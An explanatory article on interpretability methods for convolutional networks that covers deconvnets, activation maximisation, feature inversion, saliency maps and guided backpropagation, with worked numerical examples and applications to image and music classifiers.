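# Deconvolution and activation maximisation: visualising the internal layers of convolutional networks, from images to sound

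## What is being visualised, and which method answers which question

Deconvolution and activation maximisation are methods for finding out what the inner parts of a convolutional neural network respond to. A convolutional network is a chain of simple numerical operations that turns a grid of numbers, most often the pixels of an image, into a set of scores, one per class. A training procedure sets the network's weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the scores are mostly right. As a result, a network can sort photographs very well while its makers have little idea what any one of its inner numbers stands for. Researchers developed both methods on images, starting in 2009, and later applied them to networks that process sound.

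### The parts of a convolutional network

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that makes a convenient example. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer has 96 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels by 3 colours, or 147 weights. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, then adds the products and a constant (the bias) to get one number. It then shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats the calculation, until the filter has passed over the whole image. The resulting grid of numbers is a feature map, or channel, and each number in it is a unit. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, all the units in a feature map respond to the same pattern, each at its own place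 in the image.

The network then applies the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, max(x, 0), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Next, max-pooling shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small region. In this network, the regions are 3 by 3 units and start two units apart. After pooling and a rescaling of the responses across maps, the first layer yields 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. Pooling makes the network less sensitive to small shifts of the image, but it also discards the exact position of each largest value, which deconvolution has to recover.

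Layers two to five work in much the same way, but each takes the feature maps of the layer below as its input. The fifth ends in 256 maps of 6 by 6 units, or 9,216 numbers. The layers after it are fully connected and have no grid layout. Each unit in them has a separate weight for every number in the layer below, wherever in the image that number came from. The last of these layers produces one number per class, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. For visualisation, the logit is usually a better target than the probability. An image can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others, as Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) point out in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, a survey of these methods.

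The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect it. For a first-layer unit, this is the 7 by 7 patch under the filter. A pooled value depends on a 3 by 3 grid of these patches, spaced two pixels apart, so its receptive field is 11 by 11. The fields widen with every layer, and a unit in a fully connected layer can depend on the entire image.

### Why only the first layer can be displayed directly

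A first-layer filter has the same three colour channels as the photograph, so its weights can be shown as a small colour picture. In image networks, these pictures mostly show edges at various angles and blobs of colour. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) mention in passing a good reason to trust them, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Before the ReLU, a first-layer unit computes w · x + b, where w is the filter, x the patch of pixels and b the bias. Among all patches with the same norm ‖x‖, w · x is largest when x points in the same direction as w. The picture of the weights therefore shows, up to scale, the patch that excites the unit most.

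This does not work for the second layer. Lecture slides by Batra show the weights of a small network with 16 filters in its first layer and 20 in its second. Each second-layer filter has 16 planes, one for each first-layer feature map, and these cannot be combined into a meaningful colour image. One can print each plane as a greyscale square, but a bright spot then means only that the unit responds more when, say, the ninth feature map is active at that position.

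An obvious fix is to replace each feature map with the picture of its filter and add up the pictures, weighted by the connections. Erhan and colleagues describe earlier work that did this using only the strongest connections and found corner detectors in the second layer. They point out that nobody knows how many filters to keep, that leaving out the weaker ones may be misleading, and that the sum skips the non-linear steps between the layers.

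Those non-linear steps, above all max-pooling, are the main obstacle. Max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each group of first-layer units, and which unit has that value changes from one image to the next. Choi, Fazekas and Sandler (2016), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, give this as the reason why the weights of deeper layers explain so little, whereas first-layer weights mean the same thing whatever the input. They call the network's behaviour "not deterministic", which is imprecise, since pooling involves no chance and the same input always selects the same units. In a network built only from filters, ReLUs and max-pooling, a deep unit, like a first-layer unit, computes a weighted sum of the pixels, but its weights depend on the image, so there is no single filter to print.

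### Spectrograms as pictures of sound

Many audio networks take in a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency in each short stretch of time. To make one, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and computes the frequency content of each with a Fourier transform. Together, the results form something like a greyscale image, in which a drum hit is a vertical line and a held note is a stack of horizontal lines. Dieleman (2014), in *Recommending music on Spotify with deep learning*, fed a network grids of 599 time steps by 128 frequency bands, taken from 30-second excerpts of songs. Unlike in a photograph, the two axes mean different things, since moving a pattern sideways changes when the sound occurs and moving it upwards changes its pitch. Dieleman therefore slid his filters along the time axis only. Choi, Fazekas and Sandler slid theirs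 along both axes, as one would with an image. Their filters all measure 3 by 3, but the receptive field grows from 93 milliseconds by 86 hertz in the first layer to more than a second by 1,270 hertz in the fifth.

### Four questions about what a network responds to

Asking what a unit "does" can mean several things, and the methods for answering are easy to confuse because most of them produce a picture.

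**Which real inputs excite this unit?** Searching a dataset is enough to answer this. One picks a feature map, runs a large collection of inputs through the network and looks at those that gave the highest values. Dieleman did this with songs and published the results as playlists. One of his 256 first-layer filters responded to vibrato singing, another to bass drums, and another to several singers a major third apart. The results depend on how the songs are ranked. When he ranked them by average activation over the 30 seconds instead of by peak activation, he found filters that respond to drones and chords, which sound continuously.

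Near the output of the same network, the playlists were grouped by genre, such as gospel, deep house and Chinese pop. Dieleman could not tell whether the Chinese pop filter responded to the sounds of the language or to some other trait of the music, because songs of one genre have so much in common. Erhan and colleagues had already described the general difficulty of interpreting top examples. It is unclear how many to keep and how to combine them, and often only part of each input causes the high value, and that part is hard to find by inspection.

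Deconvolution shows what in a particular input excited a unit. It takes one activation produced by that input and sends it back down through the layers until it has the shape of an image again. The result looks like a fragment of the original image in which the structures that contributed most stand out. Zeiler and Fergus printed the nine strongest activations of a feature map in this form, next to the image patches they came from. For one map in the fifth layer, the patches seem to have little in common. The projections show the grass in the background of every patch, which a viewer comparing the foreground objects would probably have missed.

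A deconvolution projection always depends on a real input. On the forward pass, the network records the position of the largest value in each pooling region. These positions, called switches, determine where values are placed on the way back down. Without an input there are no switches, so there is no picture, and a different photograph gives a different picture for the same feature map. Zeiler and Fergus say that their reconstructions are "not samples from the model". A sample would be a new image drawn from what a model has learned about images in general, and a classifier has no procedure for producing one. If a projection contains a crisp, well-placed pair of dog's eyes, much of that crispness comes from the dog in the photograph, so one should be cautious about attributing it to the weights. Nine projections from nine photographs are better evidence about the feature map than one, since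 what recurs in all of them is less likely to belong to a particular photograph.

**What input would excite it most?** Activation maximisation does not use the dataset. It starts with an arbitrary input, often random noise, holds the weights fixed, and changes the input step by step so that the chosen unit responds more strongly. For a first-layer unit, this would recover the filter, by the argument about w · x above. For deeper units, the result substitutes for a filter that cannot be printed. The result contains only what the optimisation put there. The web article *How neural networks build up their understanding of images* makes this the main argument for the method, because optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany those causes in the data. In principle, this is the separation needed for the Chinese pop filter.

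Activation maximisation has two drawbacks. The basic procedure does nothing to keep the input realistic, and Qin and colleagues report that the patterns for higher layers tend to become unrealistic and hard to interpret unless one adds further constraints. Zeiler and Fergus also object that a single best input doesn't show the unit's invariances, that is, how far the input can change before the response drops. Their nine projections give some idea of this because they show the same feature map responding to different poses and shapes. However, the projections show only the variety in the dataset, so neither method can quite replace the other.

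**What has this layer kept of the input?** Feature inversion records all the activations of one layer for a given input and then reconstructs an input from them. It shows what the layer as a whole has kept, but not which unit carried a particular feature. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018), in *Understanding a Deep Machine Listening Model through Feature Inversion*, explain that each layer drops content that does not seem relevant to the task, so whatever reappears in the reconstruction must have survived up to that layer. They also summarise earlier results on the image classifier AlexNet. Reconstructions from its deepest convolutional layer still resemble the original in layout and colour, while those from the fully connected layers are poor pictures that still show recognisable details, such as an animal's facial features.

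*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) divides the field differently. It sorts the methods partly by algorithm, and so puts activation maximisation and feature inversion in one class, since both construct an input to match some target inside the network. This grouping is sensible for someone writing the software but less helpful for someone looking at the finished picture, because activation maximisation shows an extreme case that may resemble no real input, while inversion tries to recover one particular input.

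### Where the methods came from

Activation maximisation is the older of the two methods. Erhan and colleagues, at the University of Montreal, named it in June 2009 and tried it on deep belief networks and stacked denoising auto-encoders, which learn without labels. They used handwritten digits and small patches of natural images, and did not test it on convolutional networks. Deconvolution comes from a separate line of work at New York University. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, built a system that learns from unlabelled images by rebuilding each image as a sum of feature maps convolved with filters. Finding the right feature maps is a deconvolution problem, and because the model runs from features down to pixels, it can also generate samples. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*,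 added max-pooling and the switches, and projected single activations down to pixels. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus kept the downward pass, dropped the learning, and used the result to probe an ordinary trained classifier. The method is still called deconvolution, although it no longer solves a deconvolution problem because the classifier supplies the activations. According to Grün and colleagues, Simonyan and colleagues published their own visualisations of convolutional networks about a month later, including a version of activation maximisation. Choi, Fazekas and colleagues (2015), in *Auralisation of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended deconvolution to music. They applied it to a network that sorts songs into three genres and turned the results back into sound. They wrote that nobody had yet analysed spectrograms in this way.

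| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset search | A trained network, a chosen unit or feature map, a large collection of inputs | The real inputs, or patches of them, with the highest activations |
| Deconvolution | A trained network, one real input, one activation that it produced | A picture in the shape of the input, showing the structures that contributed to the activation |
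| Activation maximisation | A trained network, a chosen unit, a starting input such as noise, and usually some constraint towards realistic inputs | A synthetic input that excites the unit strongly |
| Feature inversion | All the activations of one layer for one real input, and either a constraint towards realistic inputs or a second network trained to invert the layer | A reconstruction of that input from what the layer preserves |

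## Projecting an activation back onto an image

Zeiler and Fergus project an activation back onto the image through a chain of operations they call a deconvnet. It has no weights of its own to train, because it reuses the filters of the network under study in the opposite direction.

### The way down

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass. One runs an image through the network and keeps the feature maps of every layer, along with the switches of every max-pooling layer. Next, one picks an activation, for instance the largest value in one feature map of the fifth layer, and sets all the other activations in that layer to zero. This leaves a stack of maps with a single non-zero number in it. Three operations then take that number down one layer:

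1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position recorded in its switch and fills the rest of the pooling region with zeros.
2. Rectifying sets any negative values to zero.
3. Filtering applies the transposed version of the layer's filters, which gives maps in the shape of the layer below.

One repeats these operations until the maps have the shape of the image. In a layer without pooling, the unpooling step drops out.

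The documentation for *MaxUnpool2d*, the unpooling function in the widely used software library PyTorch, gives an example with a 4 by 4 grid of the numbers 1 to 16. Max pooling in 2 by 2 regions keeps 6, 8, 14 and 16. Unpooling returns these four numbers to their original positions and puts zeros in the other twelve. The documentation calls this a partial inverse because the smaller values are lost.

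In the forward pass, a filter multiplies a window of values by its weights and adds the products to get one number. The filtering step of the projection uses the transposed filter, which multiplies all the weights by one number and adds the results to the window that the forward filter read from. Where windows overlap, the contributions add up. Zeiler and Fergus describe the same operation as flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and sliding it over the map.

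In *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) give the multi-channel version of the projection. To rebuild one map of the layer below, they convolve each map of the current layer with the flipped slice of its filter that applies to that lower map, then sum the results. They treat a fully connected layer as a convolutional layer whose filter covers the whole map, so a projection can also start near the output of the network.

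Zeiler and Fergus chose to rectify the reconstructed maps, arguing that real feature maps contain no negative values after the ReLU and reconstructed ones should not either. This step also distinguishes a deconvnet from an ordinary gradient. Their procedure has no step for the biases or the rescaling of responses across maps, both of which the network applies in the forward pass. Yu and colleagues retrained AlexNet without its rescaling layers, so the projection skips one fewer operation.

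### An edge worked by hand

A row of seven pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right, is enough to show the whole procedure. The network has one filter, with weights −1 and +1, which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour.

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Filter (−1, +1), then ReLU | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Max-pooling in pairs | 0, 4, 0, with the switch for the 4 at position 3 |
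| Unpooling, then ReLU | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Transposed filter | 0, 0, −4, 4, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last step, the 4 at position 3 multiplies both weights, which puts −4 and +4 on the two pixels the filter covered. The edge is still in the right place, with its bright side on the right, but the constant part is gone, since three of the four bright pixels come back as zero. The result indicates how to raise the activation, because either darkening the third pixel or brightening the fourth would increase it. It is not a copy of the pixels, since the input was 0 where the result is −4.

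If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the input becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4. The filter gives 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, and pooling gives 0, 4, 0 again. Any layer above would receive the same numbers for both inputs, so the pooled values and the filter alone can't distinguish them. Only the switch differs, and its new position, 4, puts the reconstructed edge in the right place: 0, 0, 0, −4, 4, 0, 0.

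In a deep network, a projection passes through several pooling layers, and the switches determine much of its layout. Zeiler and colleagues showed this in 2011 with a system that learned from unlabelled images. They started from the same fourth-layer feature map for six images (two faces, two cougars, a sunflower and a schooner) and got quite different pictures, even though the filters were the same in all six cases.

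In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Zeiler (2014) tested what happens when activations are projected back using the wrong pooling positions, or switches. He used a network that picks a value from each pooling region at random, with larger values more likely to be picked, and projected third-layer activations for a photograph of a horse. With the positions the network had picked, the projections looked much like those from max-pooling, which contain many of the edges in the image. When he drew the positions uniformly at random instead, almost all the structure disappeared, especially if he did this in the lower layers. The filters alone produced almost nothing recognisable, but wrong positions scramble a picture as well as removing information from it, so we cannot tell from this test what share of a projection comes from the switches.

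### Why "deconvolution" is a misnomer

In mathematics, to deconvolve means to recover the input of a convolution from its output. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, advise against using the word for the filtering step above and recommend "transposed convolution". In their example, a 3 by 3 filter is applied to a 4 by 4 image, which can be written as a list of 16 numbers. Sliding the filter over the image is the same as multiplying this list by a matrix C with 4 rows and 16 columns, in which each row holds the filter's nine weights and seven zeros. The result is four numbers, or a 2 by 2 map. The transposed matrix Cᵀ has 16 rows and 4 columns, so multiplying by it turns four numbers back into 16. This restores the shape of the image but in general not its content, and no matrix could recover every 16-number image from only four numbers.

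The projection cannot recover the image's overall brightness, because the first layer discards it. Adding 5 to every pixel in the row of seven gives 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9, but the filter's output is still 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0. The projection also gets the scale wrong. If the weights are doubled to −2 and +2, the same edge gives a response of 8 and comes back as −16 and +16, because the transpose multiplies by the weights a second time instead of dividing by them as an inverse would.

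The name "deconvolution" suits the 2011 system better than the 2013 procedure. For each image, the 2011 system ran ten rounds per layer. In each round it projected the feature maps down to pixels, measured the difference from the image and corrected the maps. The 2013 procedure makes a single pass and never compares its output with the image.

PyTorch's documentation for *ConvTranspose2d* lists "deconvolution" as another name for the function and adds that it does not compute a true inverse. Anyone building a deconvnet from it should turn off the bias, which is on by default. The library's unpooling function may also need the size of the original map as an input, because a 4 by 4 map and a 5 by 5 map both pool to 2 by 2.

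When pooling regions overlap, as in Zeiler and Fergus's network, one unit can have the largest value in two regions, so unpooling returns two values to the same position. The exact transpose of the pooling step would add these values. According to its documentation, PyTorch's unpooling function may give inconsistent results when positions repeat.

### What the 2013 pictures showed

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Training took about 12 days on one graphics card. They made the visualisations from the 50,000 images of the validation set, which the network had not trained on. For the displays of nine projections, they chose feature maps at random from layers two to five, which helps avoid showing only the few that happen to look good.

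A projection from a single convolutional unit can cover only that unit's receptive field. For AlexNet, which has a similar layout, Yu and colleagues give receptive fields 47 pixels across in the second convolutional layer, 87 in the third, 119 in the fourth and 151 in the fifth, in an image 224 pixels wide. Only projections from the upper layers are therefore large enough to show whole objects.

In the second layer, the projections show corners and combinations of edges and colours. The third layer shows printed text and textures such as mesh patterns. In the fourth, many feature maps are specific to a kind of object, such as dogs' faces or birds' legs. The fifth shows entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses.

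Zeiler and Fergus take the growing variety within each group of nine as a sign that higher layers are less sensitive to how an object appears. They also measured this sensitivity without projections, by shifting, rotating and scaling five images and recording how much the features changed. Small transformations had a large effect on the first layer and much less on the top one. The network's output was stable under shifts and scaling, but generally not under rotation.

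The fifth-layer map that responds to grass is probably the most persuasive example of the method, but the evidence that it does so is a viewer's interpretation of nine pictures. Covering the grass and checking whether the activation falls would have tested this directly. Zeiler and Fergus ran such tests on other images but do not report one for this map.

Zeiler and Fergus also followed feature maps through training by projecting each map's strongest activation over the whole training set at eight points between the first and sixty-fourth passes through the data. The lower layers settled within a few passes. The upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 passes, which they give as a reason to train until the network has fully converged. Some projections change abruptly between points because a different image now produces the strongest activation, so an abrupt change does not necessarily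 mean that the weights changed abruptly.

### Finding faults in an earlier network

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition with AlexNet, whose first-layer filters measured 11 by 11 pixels and moved across the image four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus looked for problems in its first two layers. They could print the first-layer filters directly, and found a mix of very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. Some filters were "dead" and showed no pattern at all, which Qin and colleagues say could be a symptom of too high a learning rate or poor starting weights. To see the second layer, Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet. Its projections contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when fine detail is sampled at points too far apart, which they blamed on the four-pixel step.

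With the filters cut to 7 by 7 and the step to two, the second-layer projections were cleaner and the network made fewer errors on the validation set. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among its first five choices.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's replication of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
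| Their revised network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| The revised network with more feature maps in layers three to five | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The paper's text gives the improvement as 1.7 points in top-5 error on the test set, but its table lists the single-network figures under validation. The 1.7 points are the difference from the 18.2% error that Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported, not from the replication's.

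An improvement of 1.6 points over the replication is substantial, but several things changed at once. The filters shrank and the step halved. The revised network also has full connections in layers three to five, where AlexNet had sparse ones because its makers had split it across two graphics cards. With the step halved, each first-layer filter is applied at about four times as many positions, so the new network does more computation per image. The revised design was better, and the projections evidently gave its makers a useful idea, but finding out how much of the gain came from removing the fault they saw would require changing one thing at a time.

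### The occlusion test

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three images to check whether the network uses the object in a photograph and whether the projections can be trusted. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most likely label and the total activation of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

The first image shows a Pomeranian dog with a ball. The projection shows the dog's face, and when the square covered the face, both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian" fell. With the face hidden and the ball visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus conclude that a projection "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map", and that the test validates the other projections in their paper.

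This is a good kind of test because it changes the input and reruns the network without using the deconvnet. However, it mainly checks location. A blurred blob over the dog's face would have passed as well as a sharp projection showing every hair, so the test doesn't support the fine detail that makes these pictures persuasive. It covers only three feature maps, all in the fifth layer and each the strongest for its image, and Zeiler and Fergus judge the match by eye. Applying the result to the many other maps in layers two to five is an extrapolation. Some of the drop may also be a reaction to the grey square itself, which is an unusual object with sharp edges.

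The other two images show that a projection from the strongest feature map can be faithful to that map and still be a poor guide to the network's classification, which combines many maps. In the second image, the strongest fifth-layer map responds to text on a car, but covering the wheel lowers the probability of the correct class most. In the third, the strongest map responds to faces, but the classification depends on the dog. These results count against Zeiler and Fergus's claim that projections implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative, which they base on the network having learned to tell classes apart.

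In a separate experiment, Zeiler and Fergus masked the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and measured how consistently the features changed, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. In layer five, masking an eye or the nose gave scores between 0.067 and 0.079, compared with 0.107 for random regions. In layer seven, the scores were nearly the same, at about 0.069 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random regions. They take the lower scores in layer five as a sign that this layer matches up parts of different dogs to some degree, although five pictures are a small sample.

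### Choices and failures

The first choice is which activations to keep before projecting back to the image. Zeiler and Fergus keep a single activation. Qin and colleagues describe a version that keeps the whole feature map, so every place where the pattern occurs contributes to the same picture. Yu and colleagues keep all the activations of a layer, to show what the layer as a whole has preserved. In their examples, background disappears from layer to layer, and more of it remains in AlexNet than in VGG, a network with 16 layers of weights. In one photograph that the network labels as a mousetrap, what remains at the end is the head of a mouse, which Yu and colleagues explain by the fact that mice and mousetraps often appear together in the images. Finding this required projecting more than one feature map, but the resulting picture doesn't show which unit responded to the mouse.

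Nine projections are better than one, but all nine come from the strongest responses. They represent at most nine images out of 50,000 and don't show what produces a moderate response, which may be more common in ordinary use.

The projected pixel values can be negative, since no ReLU follows the last filter, and their size depends on the weights as well as on the image. To display them, one has to choose a grey for zero and scale the other values around it. Scaling each picture separately makes a weak activation look as vivid as a strong one. Zeiler and Fergus state in the caption of their training figure that they artificially enhanced its colour contrast. Qin and colleagues describe the same figure as if the enhancement happened during training. Stating the scaling next to the picture helps, but using the same scaling for all pictures in a set is safer.

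The projection can also add patterns of its own. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced the fine grids in many computer-generated images to transposed convolution. When a filter's width is not a multiple of its step, the output windows overlap unevenly. With a width of 3 and a step of 2, some positions along a line receive two contributions and their neighbours one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. The backward pass through a convolution uses the same operation, so gradients can contain such grids too. In some of their experiments, Odena and colleagues found that convolutions with a step larger than one caused these grids. They also saw a less regular fine noise, which they attribute to max-pooling.

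Their experiments concern image generators and gradients, but a deconvnet uses the same operation and has fewer ways to avoid the problem. A generator can learn weights that even out the overlap, or its designers can replace the transposed convolution with simple enlargement followed by an ordinary filter. A deconvnet must use the weights and step of the classifier it visualises.

This casts some doubt on the diagnosis of AlexNet. With filters 11 pixels wide and a step of four, some pixels receive nine contributions from a full feature map and others four, a ratio of 2.25. With a width of 7 and a step of two, the counts are sixteen and nine, a ratio of about 1.8, and the grid is finer. The revised network would therefore have produced cleaner second-layer pictures even if its features had been no better. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the artefacts to the way AlexNet samples the image on the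 way up. The revised network's lower error suggests that they were at least partly right, but the projections alone cannot separate the effect of sampling from that of uneven overlap. One simple check is to fill the first-layer feature maps with a constant value and apply the transposed filters. Any grid in the result comes from the filters and their step, since no image was involved.

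## How the backward rule shapes the picture

Zeiler and Fergus presented the deconvnet as a way to run a network's operations in reverse. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that it is almost the same calculation as backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients during training. The two differ only at the ReLU, but this changes the picture a great deal and affects how much one can learn from it about the chosen unit.

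### The deconvnet as an altered gradient

The gradient of a unit's activation is the rate at which the activation changes with each input value. Backpropagation computes it from the top down, converting the gradient with respect to each layer's output (the returning signal) into the gradient with respect to that layer's input. Simonyan and colleagues compared this conversion with the deconvnet's steps for each type of layer.

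In a convolutional layer, backpropagation convolves the returning signal with the flipped filter, which is also the deconvnet's filtering step. In a max-pooling layer, only the largest value in each region affects the output, so the gradient goes to that value's position and all other positions receive zero, as in unpooling with switches. At a ReLU, backpropagation passes the returning signal where the forward input was positive and blocks it where the input was negative, because a small change to a negative input leaves the output at zero. The deconvnet instead ignores the forward input and blocks the returning signal wherever that signal is negative.

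The derivation also explains why the deconvnet needs no step for the biases. A bias only adds a constant, which does not affect how fast the output rises. Zeiler and Fergus start from the activation itself and backpropagation starts from 1, but this difference only multiplies the whole picture by a constant.

Backpropagation works for any layer, so Simonyan and colleagues applied it to logits and called the result a saliency map. For images close to a photograph I₀, the score of class c is roughly linear, S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of the score at I₀. A small change to a pixel affects the score most where |w| is largest. A colour photograph has three values of w per pixel, and the map shows the largest of the three magnitudes.

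The maps are fuzzy but show roughly where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to guide a program that separates an object from its background by colour, then drew a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation competition, their method had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winning system reached 29.9% but, unlike theirs, used more than image labels.

### Three rules at the ReLU

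Let x be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and r the signal returning to it from above. The expression 1[x > 0] equals 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The three methods send the following signal further down:

- gradient: r · 1[x > 0]
- deconvnet: r · 1[r > 0]
- guided backpropagation: r · 1[x > 0] · 1[r > 0]

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which blocks the backward signal at a ReLU if either that signal or the ReLU's forward input is negative. Four units are enough to show how the rules differ.

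| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input x | 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Returning signal r | −2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Gradient | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Unit 1 was active, and its negative signal means that raising its activation would lower the target activation. The gradient keeps this negative signal, while the other two rules set it to zero. Unit 2 was inactive, so a small change to its input would not have changed anything above it. The gradient is therefore zero, but the deconvnet passes on a 3, as if the unit had contributed. The three rules agree on units 3 and 4.

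Only the gradient is a true derivative. If its sign is kept, a pixel's value in a saliency map measures how the output would respond to a small change in that pixel. Values from the deconvnet and guided backpropagation cannot be interpreted this way, because both methods discard part of the derivative during the backward pass.

For the edge in a row of seven pixels, all three rules would give the same picture, since the only returning signal is positive and goes to an active unit. They give different pictures in deeper networks, where negative weights turn part of the returning signal negative before it reaches the next ReLU.

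### A network without pooling

Springenberg and colleagues tested whether a good classifier needs max-pooling. They replaced it with convolutional layers that move two positions at a time, which shrinks the feature maps in the same way. Their ImageNet network had 12 convolutional layers and about a sixth as many weights as AlexNet. Its top-1 error was 41.2%, close to the 40.7% that Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported for AlexNet.

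A network without max-pooling has no switches. Because the deconvnet's ReLU rule also ignores the forward pass, a projection from a given unit depends only on the weights and is the same for every input image. This produced a distinct pattern for each filter in the first three layers, but no sharp, recognisable structure in higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues attribute this to the invariance of higher units, which respond to so many different patterns that no single picture can represent them all. They argue that a reasonable picture of these units requires an input image.

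Guided backpropagation gets information about the image from the signs of the forward inputs. It gave sharp pictures for the middle and last layers of the network without max-pooling. To compare the methods more fairly, Springenberg and colleagues added 2 by 2 max-pooling to the trained network, which provided switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. The researchers acknowledge that adding pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, which was trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation still gave the cleaner pictures.

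"Striving for Simplicity" judges all of these pictures by appearance. It also remarks that the pattern of active ReLUs in a sense takes the place of the switches. Both come from the photograph, so a sharper picture may simply contain more of it.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, separated these influences by testing eight combinations on a photograph of a trilobite. They unpooled either to the switches or to the centre of each region, with or without blocking silent units, and with or without deleting negative returning signals. Deleting the negative signals made the object's edges appear, while using the switches improved clarity only slightly. When they blocked silent units as well as negative signals, which amounts to guided backpropagation, the picture stayed recognisable even with every value unpooled to the centre of its region. They considered it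 arguably crisper than the deconvnet's.

Their deconvnet pictures were also less sharp than those Zeiler and Fergus had published. They suspected that the customised AlexNet used in the 2013 work caused the difference, but could not obtain a copy to check.

### The same picture for every class

The main objection to using the deconvnet and guided backpropagation to explain a network's output is that their pictures hardly depend on which output is chosen. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) ran the backward pass through a trained VGG-16 for a photograph of a tabby cat, starting from the highest logit and then from others picked at random. The saliency map changed greatly, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

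They then measured this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, comparing the pictures for two randomly chosen logits for each photograph. The average distance between the two pictures was much larger for saliency maps than for the other methods, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights.

To explain this, Nie and colleagues analysed a small network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with many filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. For a patch of pixels y, let wᵢ be the i-th filter and vᵢ the weight that connects its unit at that position to the chosen logit. The three methods then contribute these sums to the picture of the patch:

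- gradient: the sum of vᵢ wᵢ over the filters that were active (wᵢ · y > 0)
- deconvnet: the sum of vᵢ wᵢ over the filters with a positive vᵢ
- guided backpropagation: the sum of vᵢ wᵢ over the filters that were active and have a positive vᵢ

In an idealised case, the patch has two pixels, (3, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with v = 1 and once with v = −1. The active filters are (1, 1) and (1, −1).

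The gradient adds both copies of each active filter with opposite signs, so they cancel to (0, 0). The deconvnet adds one copy of each of the four filters, which point in opposite directions and also cancel. Guided backpropagation adds one copy each of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives (2, 0), a dimmer version of the patch. Another class might swap the positive and negative weights, but the guided sum would still be (2, 0).

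With real random weights, the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise. Nie and colleagues prove that, with enough filters, the saliency map and the deconvnet picture approach random noise, while the guided picture approximates the input image. Among the active filters, the components along the patch y add up, while the others cancel on average. If the filter weights have standard deviation c, the average contribution is c/√(2π) times y/‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of y. The class enters only through the positive weights vᵢ, which just scale the result, so its influence disappears.

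The last step of the proof assumes that all patches have the same length. Patches in an ordinary photograph differ in length, and dividing by ‖y‖ gives a faint patch as much weight as a bright one. This would even out the local contrast in the recovered image.

The more values each filter covers, the more filters are needed. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The effect is so strong in convolutional networks because each filter covers only a small patch. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, even guided backpropagation produced noise. With the photograph reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still produced a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

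### Why max-pooling changes the deconvnet

In the two-pixel example, the deconvnet fails to recover the patch because it includes filters that were silent. Max-pooling mostly removes these filters, because silent units are zero after the ReLU and so the largest value in a pooling region usually belongs to an active unit. Unpooling returns the signal only to that unit, so the switches act much like the forward signs in guided backpropagation.

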